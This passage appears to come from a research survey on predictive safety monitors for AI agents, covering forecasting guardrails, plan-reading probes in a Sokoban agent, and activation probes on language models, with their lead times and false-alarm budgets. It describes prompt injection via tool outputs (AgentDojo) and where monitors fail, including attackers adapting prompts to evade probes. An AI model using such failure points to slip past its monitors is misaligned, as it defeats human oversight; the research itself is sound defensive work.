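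The guardrail had been trained with summaries, so removing them could have disrupted it. But a version trained without any forecasting did even worse, at 14.9%. This is better evidence that prediction helps than the comparison between SafePred and HarmonyGuard, because the base model stayed the same. The results also suggest that better forecasts would help only a little on these benchmarks, since most of the remaining failures persisted even with the true future.

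DreamGuard provides similar evidence. On ASSE-Security, Lin and colleagues tested a version that scored the current latent state instead of the predicted next one. It detected almost the same share of unsafe episodes, 76.1% compared with 77.2%, but raised false alarms in 25.4% of safe episodes instead of 9.8%. In this test, prediction mainly reduced false alarms. The version without prediction more often raised an alarm before the first hazardous action, in 43.2% of unsafe episodes compared with 34.8%.

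A forecast can also remove dangerous options before the agent chooses one. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state after each tool call and hides the tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state. As a backup, it can veto the current call. This is a learned version of a pre-shield. If an agent has administrator access, for example, SafeMCP can hide the tool that disables the firewall, so that the agent opens a single port instead. Without the training stage that teaches the model how the environment behaves, the score for harmful behaviour on the AgentHarm benchmark rose from 0.19 to 0.26, and the score on harmless tasks fell from 0.69 to 0.66. The training data used tools from the same benchmark, so the benefit could be smaller with unfamiliar tools.

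Xiong and colleagues came closest to measuring how early a text forecast becomes useful. They varied how much of an episode each guardrail saw, starting from the beginning, and measured how often unsafe behaviour still succeeded. Averaged over the three benchmarks, unsafe behaviour succeeded 43.2% of the time without a guardrail. With their predictive guardrail, the rate was 28.0% when it saw the first quarter of the episode, 17.5% with the first half and 7.2% with the whole episode. Qwen3Guard, a reactive guardrail, did slightly better with the first quarter, at 24.6%, because of an unusually good result on one benchmark. From the halfway point on, the predictive guardrail had the lowest rate on all three benchmarks.

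## Probes that read plans inside a Sokoban-playing agent

The shields and guardrails described so far predict an agent's future with a separate model. If the agent's own network plans its moves, a probe might be able to read those plans from the network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has no built-in world model or search procedure, but simple probes could decode the routes along which it would later push boxes.

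### The puzzle and the agent

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, the agent moves around walls in an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. When it steps into a box's square, the box moves one square in the same direction. The agent cannot pull boxes or push one into a wall or another box.

Many pushes are therefore irreversible. To push a box to the left, the agent has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two sides, so the agent can't get behind it to push it out, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. A box can also block the only way into a corridor that holds another box. Such a push leaves the level in an unrecoverable state, but the agent formally fails only when time runs out, after 115 to 120 steps.

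Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Its memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that Bush and colleagues studied, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over between moves, so the agent can continue a calculation after it starts moving.

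The DRC agent of Guez and colleagues solved 99% of test levels. I2A, an earlier agent that simulates possible futures with an explicit model, solved 84% under the same conditions. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They found, for example, that the agent solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. But behaviour alone cannot show whether the network computes future moves or applies very good rules of thumb.

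### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to answer two questions about each square of the board:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so the researchers could determine it only after the episode ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

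The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has 32 weights for each of the five answers, 160 in all, and picks the answer with the highest weighted sum. A larger probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares. Probes this small can hardly compute a route themselves. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes of the same kind on the board itself, using only whether each square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent.

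The correct answer for most squares is "never", which would again make accuracy misleading, so the researchers used the F1 score. It combines the share of predicted moves that happen with the share of actual moves that the probe predicts, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the F1 score for the second layer, averaged over the five answers.

| Probe reads | Agent's steps, from network | Agent's steps, from board | Box pushes, from network | Box pushes, from board |
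|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 3-by-3 patch | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Giving the probe the network's activations at neighbouring squares helps little, so the network seems to store each planned move at the square where it will happen. The baselines are weak, because no weighted sum over a small patch of the board can find a route through a puzzle. The probe's advantage over them still shows that the network has done computation that the probe did not have to do.

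When the one-square probe in the second layer predicts a push, it is wrong about 7% to 9% of the time, depending on the direction. Some of these errors may be correct readings of plans that the agent later dropped, because the test compares the probe's predictions with what the agent finally did. If a monitor raised an alarm over such a plan, the alarm would still be false.

### How far ahead the plan reaches

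These scores mix pushes one move away with pushes near the end of the episode. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) separated pushes by how many steps away they were. They trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on a harder set of levels. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

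This is a long lead, but it was measured only on moves the agent made, so it doesn't show how many moves predicted 50 steps ahead never happened. Taufeeque and colleagues also left the first five steps of each episode out of the probe data because the plan was still forming. Those steps matter for safety because, in levels the agent could solve only with extra computing time, it normally pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

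The plan also contains little information about timing. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action at each of the next 10 steps, and these did only somewhat better than probes that read the board. A monitor could therefore detect that a box was heading for a corner and count the pushes left on its route, but it could not easily determine whether the agent would make those pushes next or move two other boxes first.

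### Plans that change before the agent acts

The decoded plan gets better as the network computes. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The F1 scores for both questions rose over these ticks, even though the board had not changed.

They also built levels in which the obvious first move makes the level unsolvable. The agent starts next to a box, with a target beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which contains another box and target. The agent needed more time to avoid this mistake when the corridor was longer. It needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2 squares, two extra steps for 10 squares and three for 14 squares.

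The probes show why the extra time helped. In five examples with 14-square corridors, the plan after the first three ticks included the fatal push, and the agent made that push when it had no extra time. During the extra steps, the planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent pushed the box out of the way instead.

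In these levels, a probe could flag the push before the agent made it, while the level was still solvable. The lead to action would be less than one move, because the fatal push is the agent's first. The lead to harm would be more than 100 steps if harm means running out of time. The backup policy could be to wait. In a related set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it.

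An early reading can also be misleading. In another of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network planned after the first tick to push a box into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from a second box and its target. A few ticks later, the network had replaced this plan with a longer, safe route, so an alarm at the first tick would have been false. Waiting for the plan to settle would avoid some false alarms but leave less warning time.

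Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often delayed on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. On the hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. The score then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 points otherwise. Making the agent wait six steps first eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to postpone irreversible pushes while its plan is poor, though the corridor levels show that it does not always wait long enough.

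### Altering the decoded plan

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so an accurate probe doesn't prove that the decoded plan controls the agent. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and observed what the agent did. Adding a one-square probe's 32 weights for "left" to the activations at a square makes the network represent "left" more strongly there.

The researchers used 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of a similar size.

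| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights varied widely between sets, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to divert the agent. The probe weights worked far more reliably, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan. Similar changes could also correct a bad plan. Of the 200 levels that the agent never solved without extra time, it solved some immediately when a step into the corridor was added to its plan.

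All these levels were handmade. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction at a single square and checked whether the next move matched the new direction. It did in 49.3% of cases for box pushes but only 7.1% for the agent's own steps. Many of the failed box changes would have obviously ruined the level, for example by pushing a box against a wall that it later had to leave. When they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked without such a mistake, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

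The two tests are hard to compare because Bush and colleagues changed several squares and repeated the change throughout the episode. The box plan looks like the better source for a monitor, in both accuracy and influence on the agent's actions. It also covers the moves a monitor needs to catch, since only pushes can ruin a level. But the agent usually returned to a better plan once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped interfering, so even a plan that controls the agent's next move can change later.

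### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without training a probe. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that represent future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right.

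To check the labels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels accounts for at most part of this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

The channels also provide some of the missing information about timing. Some predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves beyond that. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is done, and then a short-term channel stores it. A monitor could use this difference to roughly distinguish an imminent push from a distant one.

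By examining the connections between channels, the researchers worked out how the plan forms:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. Further connections extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

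In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one became inactive during the agent's second step. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The connections in the second step encode how each move changes a position, which is part of what a world model does. The agent therefore does some lookahead itself, and a probe reads the result without repeating the simulation. But the result includes the agent's mistakes. In the corridor levels, the network had not yet connected the far box to the entrance, so its plan included the fatal push with no sign that it was fatal.

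Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the agent's moves but does not cause them, because the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The evidence is strong for the agent's own steps. Changing the path channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, while using the probe did so in 20.7%. For box pushes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. A monitor only needs to predict the agent's moves, but one that relies on correlated channels could fail in levels where the correlation doesn't hold.

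### From a decoded plan to a veto

A lookahead shield could use a decoded plan instead of simulating what the agent will do, but it would still need to test whether those moves are safe. In Sokoban, a few lines of code can detect a box pushed into a corner that is not a target. Deciding whether a level is still solvable is much harder, and no known method does it efficiently in every case. A monitor could check the decoded pushes against simple rules and, as time allows, use an exact simulator for cases the rules don't settle.

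The main experiments in these papers do not include such a monitor, veto any pushes, set a false-alarm budget or measure how many fatal pushes a probe would catch in time. The F1 scores do not measure this either, because they cover all squares and all moves, most of which are harmless. A probe could score well overall and still miss the rare plans that make a level unsolvable, especially if those plans form only just before the agent acts.

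The data for a first test would be easy to collect. Researchers could record the decoded plan at every tick and use a solver to find the push that made each failed level unsolvable. They could then set the alarm threshold on levels the agent solved, and measure how many moves before that push the alarm came in the failed levels.

Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case for reading plans with probes. The whole board is visible, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the network's memory matches the board square by square, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. Bush and colleagues found similar representations in a more conventional network without a recurrent memory, and they report preliminary results for a simple version of Pacman, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan in this way. A language model's activations don't map onto a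 board, so a probe has to find signs of a coming failure without that guide to their location.

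## Probes on language models: how early they fire and at what false-alarm rate

The Sokoban probes decoded a plan move by move, but probes on language models rarely do. Most only distinguish failures from successes, some almost perfectly. High accuracy does not show whether an alarm comes before the failure, or how many safe responses would also trigger one. De Negri and colleagues measured both for repetition loops. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how many failures probes catch within a fixed limit on false alarms, including for agents about to act.

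### Measuring alarms against the onset

PREWARN, a protocol by De Negri and colleagues, works for any failure that begins at an identifiable token. A person or a language model marks the onset in every failing response. The researchers then set the alarm threshold to meet the false-alarm budget on validation data held out from training, and time the first alarms on new responses.

They tested it on Apertus, Llama and Mistral, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts, which covered mathematics, programming, medicine and following instructions. A response counted as a failure only if it entered a loop and stayed in it until the token limit. In the main test set, this happened in 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

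The language model Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses that reached the limit and quoted the text where each loop began. Reviewers checked its judgements on the test data by hand. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of them, depending on the model. In ten of Apertus's responses, the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did. Errors of this size can make an alarm seem to come before a loop when it actually came after the loop began.

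The table shows results for linear probes that read each model's own activations. "Early" is the share of first alarms that came before the onset of harm. "Lead" is the median number of tokens from the alarm to the onset, and it is negative when the alarm came after the onset.

| Model | Early, 1% budget | Lead, 1% budget | Early, 5% budget | Lead, 5% budget | Early, 10% budget | Lead, 10% budget |
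|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 43% | −38 | 66% | 172 | 75% | 253 |
| Llama | 18% | −250 | 59% | 137 | 72% | 368 |
| Mistral | 8% | −300 | 26% | −108 | 38% | −57 |

At the 5% false-alarm budget, the probes raised an alarm in at least 99% of the loops on every model. The typical alarm came before the onset on Apertus and Llama but after it on Mistral. At the 1% budget, it came after the onset on all three models.

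De Negri and colleagues describe an earlier loop detector by Duan and colleagues that had much longer lead times, 1,306 to 1,872 tokens, but raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of healthy cases. Duan and colleagues also tested it on different models, with equal numbers of healthy and looping responses.

A monitor that flagged tokens at random, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise 25% of its alarms before the loop began on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. The probes clearly beat these figures on Apertus and Llama, but less clearly on Mistral. Simple rules based on repeated text or unusual confidence did little better than chance on any model, because neither sign appears until the loop has completed one cycle. On Mistral, the probe's typical alarm still came earlier than the typical alarm from these rules.

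De Negri and colleagues also trained adapted probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the layers below the probe. At the 5% budget, the longest median lead of any adapted probe was 232 tokens on Apertus, 236 on Llama and −44 on Mistral. Adaptation more than doubled the share of tokens flagged in the 256 before the onset, but raised the share of early alarms much less, because most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early one.

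Even a 5% false-alarm budget produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Of 1,000 responses from Apertus, about 32 would loop, and the plain probe would warn before the onset in about 21 of them. It would also raise an alarm in about 54 of the 968 responses that don't loop. Those false alarms may be acceptable if the system generates a new response after each alarm, but not if a person has to review each one. De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on an alarm prevents the loop.

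Response length alone may also explain part of the lead. On Apertus and Llama, a loop typically begins after most healthy responses have ended, so a probe could raise early alarms just by detecting that a response is long. The comparison includes no simple rule that tests this directly, such as one that raises an alarm once a response is longer than 95% of healthy ones. On Apertus, some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than length. Long before the onset, the adapted probes flagged more tokens in looping responses than in healthy ones at any of the first 2,048 positions. On Llama, however, long healthy responses reached the same level of flags as looping ones.

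### Prompts of a new kind

De Negri and colleagues trained the probes on five sources of prompts and kept two others, competitive programming and medical reasoning, for a separate test with the same thresholds. In that test, the plain probes still detected nearly all the loops, but fewer of them before onset. The share of early alarms fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The median alarm now came after the onset on all three models.

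False alarms also fell, to less than 1% of healthy responses, below the 5% budget. The probes seem to score both healthy and looping responses lower on these prompts, which makes the old threshold too high. A threshold set on the new prompts might restore some of the lost warning, but the published results do not include one.

The adapted probes did better on average but were uneven. On Apertus, the best one warned before every loop, but there were only 24. On Llama, one warned before 95% of the loops in programming responses but only 2% of those in medical ones, so a developer who adds a new use for a model would have to measure the probe's lead again.

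### Why AUROC hides the timing

Most papers summarise a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUROC requires one score per response, so for a monitor that scores every token, De Negri and colleagues use the highest token score.

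The AUROC does not depend on where that highest score occurs. In an extreme case, a rule raises an alarm only at the last token of a response that reaches the limit. Nearly every such response is a loop, so the rule has an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus, even though its typical alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the onset.

De Negri and colleagues showed the same thing by altering the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998. At the 1% budget, 24% of its alarms were early. When they kept only the highest score in each response and set the rest to the minimum score, 1% were early. When they shuffled the scores within each response, 96% were early. All three versions have the same AUROC and threshold, because every response keeps its highest score. The shuffled version could not work in practice, since it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.

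AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing between probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 versions of the Apertus probe by AUROC on validation data, and again by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each version flagged in the test. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the probes by the share of tokens they flagged on validation data predicted the test ranking much better, with an agreement of 0.94.

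The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) of a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, no better than guessing.

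### A probe that reads an agent before it acts

Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. The probes read its activations after a tool had returned the planted instruction and before the agent wrote its next action, and predicted whether the agent would go on to do what the attacker wanted. An alarm at this point leaves time to stop the next action, but Gao did not measure how many steps later the harm occurred.

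The agent attempted each case ten times, and its behaviour varied between attempts. Gao counted a false alarm for a case if any of its safe attempts raised an alarm, and a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Of the 82 cases in which the agent reached the planted instruction, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt. The text monitor in the table combined word statistics, details of the task and forecasts by a larger language model.

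| Monitor | Unsafe cases detected, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Unsafe cases detected, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |
| Probe on the last token | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text monitor | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Last-token probe with text monitor | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |

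The probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92, yet it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. This can happen if, for example, 8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe cases has to lie above every unsafe case, so the probe detects nothing. AUROC takes every threshold into account, including many that would raise far too many false alarms.

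The experiment's design widened the gap, because the AUROC of 0.92 compares single attempts while the detections count whole cases. A safe case has up to ten chances to raise a false alarm, so its highest score determines where the threshold must be. The last-token probe, which Gao had chosen in advance as the main one, had an AUROC of 0.80 when scored by case.

Gao had also decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases. It had only 38, so Gao labels the result "support-insufficient". Detecting both missing cases would have raised the first probe's rate only to 5%. The exact rate is still uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the last-token probe's 2 of 38 runs from 0.6% to 17.8%. The test also covered only one model, one type of attack and four groups of tasks, and all the detections at the 5% budget came from the group that used the messaging program Slack.

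With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of safe cases and the text monitor in 20%. If the test cases had resembled the cases used to set the threshold, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms. The two sets contained different planned tasks, and the threshold set on one was too loose for the other. In the loop experiments, a change of prompts had instead made the threshold too strict.

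### How false alarms add up

An agent may take many actions in one task, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor raises a false alarm in a share *p* of its checks, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of its checks and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task with one check per step, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 0.5% of its checks.

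Checks within one task are seldom independent. With ten checks at a 5% false-alarm rate each, the rate per task stays at 5% if the same harmless feature of a task sets off all ten alarms, and reaches 50% if no two checks ever raise an alarm in the same task. Gao concludes that the rate per check does not determine the rate per task, so developers have to measure the rate per task directly. The same is true of a shield that checks every proposed action.

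The effect is much larger for a monitor that scores every token. De Negri and colleagues avoid this by applying their false-alarm budget to whole responses. On Apertus, randomly flagging about one token in 10,000 would use up a 5% budget. Even a probe that misclassified only 1% of tokens could interrupt most long responses.

### How many safe cases a threshold needs

A threshold that meets the budget on validation data may exceed it later, because the validation cases are only a sample. Gao therefore accepts a threshold only if there is 95% confidence that it will meet the budget on new cases of the same kind. For a 5% budget, this requires at least 59 independent safe cases:

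1. The strictest threshold that *m* safe cases can provide is the highest score among them. The monitor then raises an alarm only for scores above it.
2. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all safe cases would score above it.
3. That can happen only if none of the *m* sampled cases came from the top 5% of scores.
4. Each case has a 95% chance of missing the top 5%, so all *m* miss it with a probability of 0.95^*m*.
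5. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59.

By the same formula, a 10% budget needs 29 cases and a 1% budget needs 299. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one.

Another of Gao's tests fell short of this minimum. It used ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of agents that work in a web browser. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but the data contained only 23 independent safe cases, too few to set a usable threshold. Gao's procedure never raises an alarm in that situation, so the paper does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

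A monitor calibrated on the minimum of 59 safe cases is still very strict. Its threshold is the highest score among those cases, which only about 1.7% of new safe cases would exceed on average. That is a third of the allowed 5%, so the monitor misses failures that a 5% false-alarm rate would have caught. More data allow a lower threshold. On AgentDojo, Gao had 100 safe cases and could use the second-highest score, which about 2% of new safe cases would exceed on average. Some of the missed detections at the "5%" budget therefore result from requiring confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within 5%, rather than from the probe.

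De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds without such a margin. At the 1% budget, the plain probes raised false alarms in 1.2% to 1.5% of healthy test responses. Neither method protects against a change in the kind of task, as the 18.7% on AgentDojo shows.

### What probes cost

The main argument for probes is that they need almost no extra computation. The monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only one weighted sum per token. Gao found that copying the activations from one layer of the 7-billion-parameter agent caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for eight requests at once, although these figures exclude the probe's own calculation. By contrast, guardrails that write out a forecast can multiply an agent's token use several times.

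The adapted probes need more compute than the plain ones. They change the layers they read, but the model itself has to stay the same, so the system must run the adapted layers a second time for every token. In the loop experiments, the plain probes already provided most of the early alarms, so the extra compute added little warning time.

Because probes need little computation, they are most useful when a system has to check every conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained the probes on invented conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including real medical notes. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models that read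 the text. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, not counting the computation that produces the activations.

With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, but in ordinary use far fewer would be. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested should act alone where false alarms affect users directly. They also found that single words could cause the probe to make errors. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

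The obvious use for such a probe is as a first filter. McKenzie and colleagues sent only the conversations with middling probe scores to a language model, then averaged its score with the probe's. This arrangement, called a cascade, often matched the language model's accuracy with a half to a third of the computation. It did not beat the strongest language model's best result, but it came close with much less computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea within a single probe, which starts with a linear score and calculates more complex combinations of activations only if that score is uncertain.

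Google has deployed probes of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid here because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The best probes were about as accurate as classifiers that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

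The main obstacle was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor.

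These probes read the user's request, so they can raise an alarm before the model starts its response. This gives a long lead to action, but the lead to harm can't be measured because the probes classify the request rather than predict a particular failure with an onset. In Gao's study, a probe also had to predict from the request whether a small Llama model would refuse to answer. At the 5% budget, it detected 72% of refusals, compared with 61% for a text monitor that included forecasts by a larger language model.

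Gao points out that a model calculates its activations from the text it has received, so an ideal reader of that text could predict everything the probe can. The better result therefore does not mean that the activations held information missing from the text. Real text monitors fall short of an ideal reader, and the probe can use computation the model has already done. A probe still cannot warn of a failure if nothing in the text so far indicates it. De Negri and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the late alarms on Mistral, where the signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

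## Lead time compared: shields and probes

Like a shield, a probe can stop an action before it runs if the system waits for the probe's score before releasing the action. So if shields warn earlier, the difference must be in lead to harm, which the monitors described so far limit in very different ways.

| Monitor | What it reads | When the alarm is available | Limit on lead to harm | What it assumes | Cost of a check |
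|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved safety game | State and action | Before or after the proposal | None | A correct abstraction | A lookup, after a full analysis in advance |
| Bounded-prescience shield | Emulator state and action | After the proposal | 5 steps | An exact, deterministic simulator | Up to 1.9 million paths |
| Latent shield | Latent state and action | After the proposal | 2 or 6 steps | An accurate learned model and past violations | At most 120 predicted steps on the cliff road |
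| AMBS | Latent state and action | After the proposal | 30 steps, about 2 seconds | Small model error and accurate critics | Up to 7,680 predicted steps |
| Predictive safety filter | State and action | After the proposal | Not fixed by the horizon | Bounded model error and a terminal safe set | An optimisation over the whole plan |
| Latent safety filter | Camera images and action | After the proposal | Set by the learned value function | An accurate model and value function | One predicted step |
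| SafePred | Screen description, action and plan | After the proposal | No fixed horizon | A language model that can foresee the harm | 7 to 19 seconds |
| Sokoban plan probe | The agent's memory | Before the move | How far ahead the plan reaches | A plan that doesn't change, and a separate safety test | A few weighted sums per square |
| Loop probe | Activations at each token | As the model generates each token | When the signal first appears | Prompts like those used to set the threshold | One weighted sum per token |

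### What sets the limit

A shield that relies only on rollouts cannot raise an alarm more than *H* steps before the violation, however good its model is. Adding a value function or a terminal safe set removes this limit.

A predictive safety filter deliberately intervenes at the last moment when a safe plan still exists, so a longer lead is not always better. If the filter in the earlier example braked 200 metres before the lorry instead of 42, it would have a longer lead to harm but would keep the car off road it could safely use. Ranking by median lead would put a good filter near the bottom even if it prevented every collision. A better measure is how often the alarm comes before the last recoverable state.

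A probe can't warn of a failure until the network represents something that distinguishes it, however much computation the probe uses. In Sokoban, probes could decode some box moves 50 steps ahead, but in the corridor levels the network's early plan didn't indicate that a push was fatal. An engineer can lengthen a shield's rollout to get an earlier warning, but this takes more computation and accumulates more error.

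### Probes on imagined states

Like a probe, latent shielding's violation classifier takes a list of numbers from inside a neural network and labels it safe or unsafe. It differs from an ordinary probe in that it trains together with the network it reads, and in that the shield applies it to states the world model has imagined, whereas a probe reads what the agent's own network has computed.

The resemblance is closer still in *ContactGuard* (2026), a monitor for robots that grasp objects. It trains a world model without failure labels, freezes it and fits a linear probe to the predicted latent state:

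P(fail) = σ(*w* · *z̃* + *b*)

Here *z̃* is the state predicted *K* steps ahead, rescaled. The formula is almost the same as the one for the loop probe of De Negri and colleagues. The prediction starts before the gripper closes and ends shortly afterwards, because whether a grasp succeeded is more likely to show once the gripper has closed. The alarm can therefore come before contact, although the evidence would normally appear only afterwards.

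Choosing between a shield and a probe thus partly means choosing which network to use. A probe reads the agent's network, which computes what the agent will do, while a shield uses a world model, which computes how the environment will respond.

### What activations can reveal

Gao gives a formal version of the point that a model's activations contain no information beyond its input. Let *O* be everything the network has received, *A* its activations and *Y* the future failure. If the network computes *A* from *O* without any randomness, then

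I(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

The left side is the mutual information between the failure and the activations when *O* is known, which measures how much the activations add to a prediction of the failure. It is zero because *O* determines *A*.

But a shield may receive less than *O*. SafePred's world model, for example, receives a text description of the screen and only the agent's recent steps, so the agent's activations may reflect information the shield never received. Gao requires any claim about a probe to state such omissions.

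Neither a shield nor a probe can reveal an event that nothing in its input indicates, though a shield can assign the event a probability. If the agent chooses its action partly at random, the proposed action can add information. In 31 of the 82 cases in Gao's AgentDojo test, some attempts were safe and others unsafe. If two attempts differ only in the random choice of the next words, a probe that reads the network before that choice gives both the same score, but a shield that checks the finished proposal can distinguish them.

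A probe can sometimes warn of consequences that the agent doesn't foresee. Suppose an agent is about to change the computer's version of Python, unaware that this will break other programs. The agent's activations may still represent the intended command, and a probe trained on past outcomes could have learned to associate that command with harm. If the training data contained no similar command, the probe would probably miss the danger. A world model with general knowledge of software might still predict the damage.

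### Why the published lead times cannot be ranked

AMBS can warn at most about two seconds before a violation in the Atari games. With false alarms capped at 5%, De Negri and colleagues' main probes had median leads of 137 to 232 tokens on Apertus and Llama. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, that is 2.7 to 4.6 seconds.

These figures don't show that probes warn earlier. The shield's two seconds are the maximum its settings allow, whereas the probe figures are measured medians for a different failure. The conversion from tokens to seconds also depends on the hardware. At 100 tokens a second, the same leads would be half as long, but the system would have just as many chances to stop.

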